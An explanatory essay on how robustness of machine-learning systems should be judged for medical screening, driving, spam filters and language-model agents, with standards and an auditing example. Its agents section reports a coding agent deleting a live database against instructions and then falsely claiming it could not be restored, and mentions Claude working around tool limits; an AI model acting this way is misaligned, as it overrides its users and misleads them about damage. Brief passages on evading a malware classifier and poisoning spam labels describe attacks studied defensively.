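- Outcome consistency stayed low, so agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. They chose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they know more ways to solve a task.
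- Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many still did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.
- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones at telling their successes from their failures.
- The latest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

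Progress in one respect therefore did not guarantee progress in another, even within a single dimension. A developer who reported only calibration could show clear improvement on GAIA while users still could not tell which answers to check.

Errors in a benchmark can distort these measurements too. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost all agents.

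The study covers only two benchmarks, with one way of running the agents on each, and includes no deliberate attacks. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues also set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. They acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective and that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults.

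The overall score is also a poor guide to whether an agent is useful, because Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of capability. Suppose an agent solves the same 10 tasks out of 100 on every run, under every disturbance, and always correctly identifies which ones it has solved. It gets full marks for outcome consistency, robustness and predictability even though it fails 90% of the tasks.

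## Which definition suits which deployment

A buyer can rarely afford to test a network for every kind of robustness. Four questions about the deployment help the buyer decide which kinds to test.

1. Who or what causes the inputs to change? Opponents call for worst-case tests, and accidental changes for failure rates under realistic conditions.
2. Does a person have time to act? If not, a warning is useful only when it triggers an automatic response.
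3. What does an error cost? The answer sets the tolerance, and the point at which the network should hand a case to someone else.
4. Does anyone learn the truth later? If so, the buyer can measure accuracy in use. Otherwise the evidence has to come from tests before deployment or from deliberate checks afterwards.

A decision threshold can shift greatly depending on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose missing a diseased eye does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary referral. If the probability of disease is p, the expected harm is 20p for sending the patient home and 1 − p for referring them. Referral is the better choice whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A clinic that uses this rule needs probabilities that are well calibrated near 5%, where most calibration tests give little information.

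The correct diagnosis can also become known sooner for some patients than for others. When a network screens for eye disease, specialists examine the patients it refers, so they find false alarms within weeks, but a missed disease may go undetected for years. A clinic that relied on complaints to judge networks would therefore underrate one that refers patients readily and overrate one that often misses disease.

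| Deployment | Main cause of change | Time for a person to act | Cost of an error | When the truth emerges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical screening | Cameras, patients, staff | Minutes to weeks | Missed disease or a needless referral | Months or years, mostly for people referred |
| Driving | Weather, light, unusual road users | Seconds or less | Up to death | At once after a crash, seldom after a near miss |
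| Spam and malware filters | Opponents who adapt | None for most items | From a nuisance to a break-in | Hours or days |
| Language-model agents | New requests, changed tools, hidden instructions | Depends on whether the agent waits for approval | From wasted time to lost data | Quickly for visible results, late for side effects |

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Google's eye-screening system in Thailand showed that the usefulness of a warning depends on the arrangements for dealing with it. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), and a specialist's assessment of a photograph could take ten weeks.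 The system could give one in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

The designers made the system reject poor photographs to protect that accuracy. The nurses often worked in bad light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected photographs had to visit a specialist elsewhere on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections delayed the other patients.

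This system met the requirement that a network detect when it is uncertain, but its abstentions made patients miss a day's work. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers therefore changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This improved the human-machine system without changing the network.

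Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested a neural network on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The network detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who re-read every image as a safeguard detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

The right rate of abstention is still hard to find. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked Google's system after it had screened about 600,000 people in India. The system rejected 20.9% of a random sample of photographs, whereas human graders found 13.1% unusable. It rejected about a third of the photographs from patients over 60.

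A different system in a public clinic in Punjab had the opposite fault. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, report that graders could not assess 50 of 686 eyes, and that the system rejected only four. Cataracts, which need treatment themselves, accounted for 21 of the 50. The researchers had chosen this system after testing three commercial products, one of which found disease in 89% of eyes when the graders found it in about 27%. (They also sealed the windows of the examination rooms, because pupils widen in the dark and admit more light to the camera. A dark photograph can come from a room that is too bright.)

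Brant and colleagues suggest a good way to check a screening system's accuracy despite selective referral. About once a quarter, they drew roughly 400 photographs at random from everything the system had screened, including those of people it had sent home, and three eye doctors graded each one. All 146 patients with severe or worse disease had received a referral. That is reassuring, but a system with a true miss rate of 2% would still show no misses in a sample this size about one time in twenty. The study also left out photographs on which the graders could not agree, and these were probably among the hardest.

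A correct referral helps only if the patient sees an eye doctor. Of the 64 people referred in Punjab, staff could reach 28 by phone, and only nine of those had seen one. Eleven said they hadn't gone because of the harvest. A clinic that wants to prevent blindness should count completed visits as well as correct answers.

For screening, accuracy in each ordinary condition and informative uncertainty matter most, because the changes happen by chance and a specialist has days to look at a doubtful case. Correction matters less unless the doctor has other information, and heat maps would be worth using only if a trial with doctors showed that they help. Certificates against tiny pixel changes are a poor use of a clinic's budget.

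### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for a screening system comes from comparing outcomes with and without it. A Swedish trial did this for mammograms, the X-ray pictures used to look for breast cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI system's score determined who read each woman's pictures:

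1. The system scored each examination from 1 to 10, on a scale that gave each score to about a tenth of examinations.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologists looked first at the plain pictures and then at the system's marks on suspicious areas.
4. The radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% for further tests, unless the alarm was obviously false.
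5. If the system failed to process an examination, radiologists read it in the ordinary way.

In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) adds the counts. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next one is due or within two years.

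| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise them by more than 20%, and it succeeded. It did not show a reduction, so ecancer's headline overstates the result.

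The higher detection rate is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may have saved some lives, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. The reduction in work is clearer. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings with AI than without it (46,345 versus 83,231).

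The trial measured the human-machine system directly, so nobody had to guess how radiologists would respond to the scores. The scores only had to rank the women well enough to direct the second reader to the right ones, so they didn't need to be calibrated probabilities.

The trial says less about how the system would perform under other conditions, because it took place in one country with one type of X-ray machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. In *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of the same AI system on a different machine. They X-rayed an artificial breast containing a suspicious lump five times at the same settings, and the lump's score ranged from 33 to 56 out of 100. Scores may vary less in practice, because an artificial breast may be unlike anything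 in the training data and the system normally combines four views, which should steady the result. The trial's averages also already include any such instability in the older version. Still, chance might decide whether one or two radiologists read the images of a woman near the cut-off. A hospital that has different machines or installs the new version should repeat this cheap test, then compare the system's results with its own double reading for a while.

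### Driving

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. It discarded the record of her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but its designers had added a one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her.

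The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needed 20² / (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop. It was about 112 metres from Herzberg when its sensors first detected her. At 1.2 seconds before impact it was 24 metres away, too close to stop, but immediate braking could have cut its speed to about 8 metres a second by the time it reached her.

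This system nominally had human oversight. The Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision among the contributing factors. That finding fits the facts, but a design that depends on someone watching a road where almost nothing happens is likely to fail.

For driving, stability from one moment to the next matters a lot, and developers should report it separately for night, rain and unusual road users. Uncertainty estimates are useful if the car itself acts on them. For example, software that can't tell a bicycle from a pedestrian can still slow down for either. Human correction at the moment of decision matters little, and explanations are mainly useful to investigators afterwards.

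Evidence from the road accumulates slowly. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no worse than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Injuries are more common, so fewer miles are needed to compare injury rates. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the driverless taxi company, compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. A record like that justifies deployment in similar places, but not on snowy roads, where the fleet has hardly driven.

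### Spam and malware filters

In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the security company Skylight Cyber described how it fooled a commercial malware detector based on machine learning. Its researchers appended text from a video game to malicious files. The files still worked as malware, but the detector classified most of them as harmless. The researchers did not have to keep the change small, and Gilmer and colleagues objected to pixel limits because attackers may not face that constraint.

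Opponents can also falsify the labels that arrive after a model makes its predictions. Elie Bursztein of Google wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail. A company that retrains its filter on users' reports therefore needs some labels from people it trusts.

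For a spam filter, speed of recovery can matter more than stability. Suppose a new campaign sends a million spam messages a day for a week. A filter that never changes and catches 90% of them lets 700,000 through. A second filter catches only half on the first day but, after retraining, catches 99% on each of the other six, so it lets through 500,000 + 60,000 = 560,000. This reasoning suits spam better than malware, because a single malicious file can ruin a company.

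A message filter handles too many messages for people to correct most of its decisions. If a service receives a billion messages a day and sends one in 10,000 to reviewers, they still have 100,000 to read each day. The filter can abstain by moving a message to a quarantine folder, which does little harm if the message is an advertisement but more if it is a job offer. Detailed explanations may do harm, because they show an attacker what to change next.

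The buyer of a malware or spam filter should ask for tests by attackers who know the defence and can adapt to it. These attackers should be allowed to make any change that leaves the malware working or the spam readable. The supplier should also report how much legitimate mail the filter blocks and how long it took to recover from earlier attacks.

### Language-model agents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune's *AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database even though Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission. It then falsely stated that nobody could restore the data. Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses for development from those customers rely on.

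No attacker was involved and the request to change nothing was clear, so an invariance test with noisy inputs would probably not have predicted the failure. The agent's account of the damage was also wrong, so an owner can't rely on an agent's own explanation to decide what to do next. Anthropic's 2026 investigation of Claude working around limits on its tools shows that such problems occur in more than one product.

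Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of an agent's actions has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A person who must approve all 1,000 actions will soon approve them without reading. If only five are irreversible, such as deleting records or sending money, asking for approval of just those five is far more realistic.

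For agents, the most important criterion is that people can stop an action before it happens or undo it afterwards. Limits on what the agent can do should hold in the worst case, and engineers should build them outside the model, where a prompt can't remove them. Consistency also matters, since the agent reliability study found that agents often fail at tasks they solved in another run. Stated confidence is less useful, because an agent can be rightly confident of finishing the task and still damage something else on the way.

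Before giving an agent access to live data, a company should test it repeatedly with reworded instructions and failing tools, test it against an adaptive attacker, and successfully practice restoring everything the agent could delete. The restore drill takes the least effort of these, and it also reduces the harm an error would do, because a deletion that would have been catastrophic becomes an inconvenience.

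### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, separates the demands that the CVPR tutorial groups under robustness. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, disregard or override its output, and stop it, and that providers help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It treats robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which may be achieved partly through backup plans, but it puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

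The Act therefore supports the narrower use of the word, though it still requires most of what the wider use covers. The main exception is uncertainty, since none of these articles explicitly requires calibrated confidence. Providers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. An eye-screening network would normally belong to the later group.

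Two other sets of rules are much looser. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023.

| | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 24029, Part 1 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Law for high-risk systems | Background report | Voluntary |
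| Place of robustness | Beside accuracy and cybersecurity | The whole subject | Part of being valid and reliable |
| Explanation | Separate duty | Outside the definition | Separate characteristic |
| Human oversight | Separate duty | Outside the definition | Part of managing risk |
| Numerical thresholds | None | Set case by case | Set by each organisation |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (Part 1, 2021) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no system can do. NIST's framework uses the narrower phrase "a variety of circumstances" and adds that a robust system should limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. This addition comes close to an older definition from software engineering, the ability "to react appropriately to abnormal conditions", which *Accountability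 of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (Scaramuzza, 2025) traces to Bertrand Meyer. A network that analyses eye photographs and rejects a black one meets Meyer's definition but not ISO/IEC's, because it has not maintained its performance.

Part 1's guidance on evaluation is more useful than its definition of robustness. Evaluators state their goals and measures, plan and run the tests, analyse and interpret the results, and then decide whether the system met the goals. Part 1 also distinguishes statistical methods, which measure performance on chosen data, from formal methods, which prove a property over a whole range of inputs, and empirical methods, which rely on trials and expert judgement. The Thai clinic study was empirical in this sense, and it revealed patients' wasted journeys that statistical testing on stored photographs would have missed.

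Part 2 of the series covers formal methods. In late 2025, a third part on attacks and distribution shift was still in preparation.

### Whether anyone can assess an abstract definition

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a general definition gives a company nothing to test. Someone still has to make the choices that the four-part definition spells out, and companies could make convenient choices that satisfy the law only superficially.

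Two published studies tested the robustness of networks that diagnose disease from medical images. One tried six kinds of attack, at three strengths, on a network that diagnoses kidney cancer from tissue samples. The other trained a network to diagnose tuberculosis using chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American X-rays. Both studies measured robustness by the change in AUROC, but neither test could replace the other.

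Their remedy is to add standards for particular fields to the general ones. Each would list the changes that matter in that field and link them to suitable tests. A public collection of methods would accompany the standards. It would be open to suggestions from companies and easier to update than a formal standard. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies supports this approach, since it asks for a range of technical options and, where relevant, specifications for particular uses.

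The criticism of the definition is right, and the fixed lists would make it harder for a supplier to leave out the dim room. But standards for each field take years to write, and the companies that suggest tests will know which ones their products pass. A buyer can avoid much of the problem now by writing the missing choices into the contract.

### Auditing a robustness claim

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, propose what an audit of a robustness claim should cover. They define such a claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions, as judged by stated criteria. A test produces observations, but an auditor has to judge whether all the evidence, including logs and documentation, supports the claim. The auditor's access also limits what they can conclude. An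 auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can't check whether the test photographs were in the training data.

Researchers derived 43 requirements from 74 research papers and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and comments from two practitioners led to a 44th requirement, which covers outside suppliers. Auditors should identify the external models, data and services a system depends on, and ask what happens if they fail or change. This requirement would have covered the Thai clinics' internet connections.

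The survey is weak evidence that the list works, because few people would disagree that an audit should state its scope or document its findings. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tried the requirements in a real audit, and a small clinic could hardly meet all 44. The definition of a claim is the most valuable part, because it rules out promises that nobody could disprove.

### A sample claim for the eye-screening network

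The following claim is invented, like the clinic. It concerns the clinic's final decisions, not just the network's answers.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.1 of the network, camera model A, and one specialist who reviews every photograph the network flags |
| Target | The final decision to refer or not, which is right if it matches the majority view of three eye doctors who examine the patient without seeing the network's output |
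| Modifier and domain | Lighting, in the main room and the dim room, with their usual lamps |
| Tolerance | With 95% confidence, accuracy is at most 5 points lower in the dim room, and at least 90% of diseased eyes lead to a referral in each room |
| Workload | The specialist reviews at most 300 of every 1,000 photographs when one in five is dim |
| Test | 1,000 ordinary patients, with one eye photographed in both rooms in random order, and the photographs shuffled before review |
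| Not covered | Other cameras, deliberate manipulation, the quality of explanations |
| Renewal | A new test after any change of software, camera, lamps or specialist, and a check of 400 random patients each quarter |

The clinic would fail, because its accuracy falls by 12.5 points on dim photographs, even with a specialist reviewing the ones the network flags. Its final decisions are 97% accurate on clear photographs. On the 200 dim ones, the network makes 80 errors and flags 120 photographs, which contain 55 of those errors. The other 25 go unreviewed and the specialist makes 6, so 31 errors remain and accuracy is 84.5%. The clinic's overall accuracy of 94.5% does not show this fall.

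Suppose the clinic then has the specialist review every dim photograph as well. The workload rises to 280 per 1,000, within the limit, and accuracy in the dim room rises to 95%. The clinic changes the first line of the claim and repeats the test. This time b = 40 patients get the right decision only in the main room, and c = 20 only in the dim room. With n = 1,000 patients, the highest plausible fall in accuracy is about

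(b − c)/n + 1.645 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.033

or 3.3 points, so this part of the claim passes. If 250 of the patients have diseased eyes and 235 of them get a referral in each room, the lowest plausible detection rate is about 91%, and the auditor can accept the whole claim. With 230 referrals it would be about 89%, and the auditor would have to reject the claim, although the observed rate of 92% is above the minimum.
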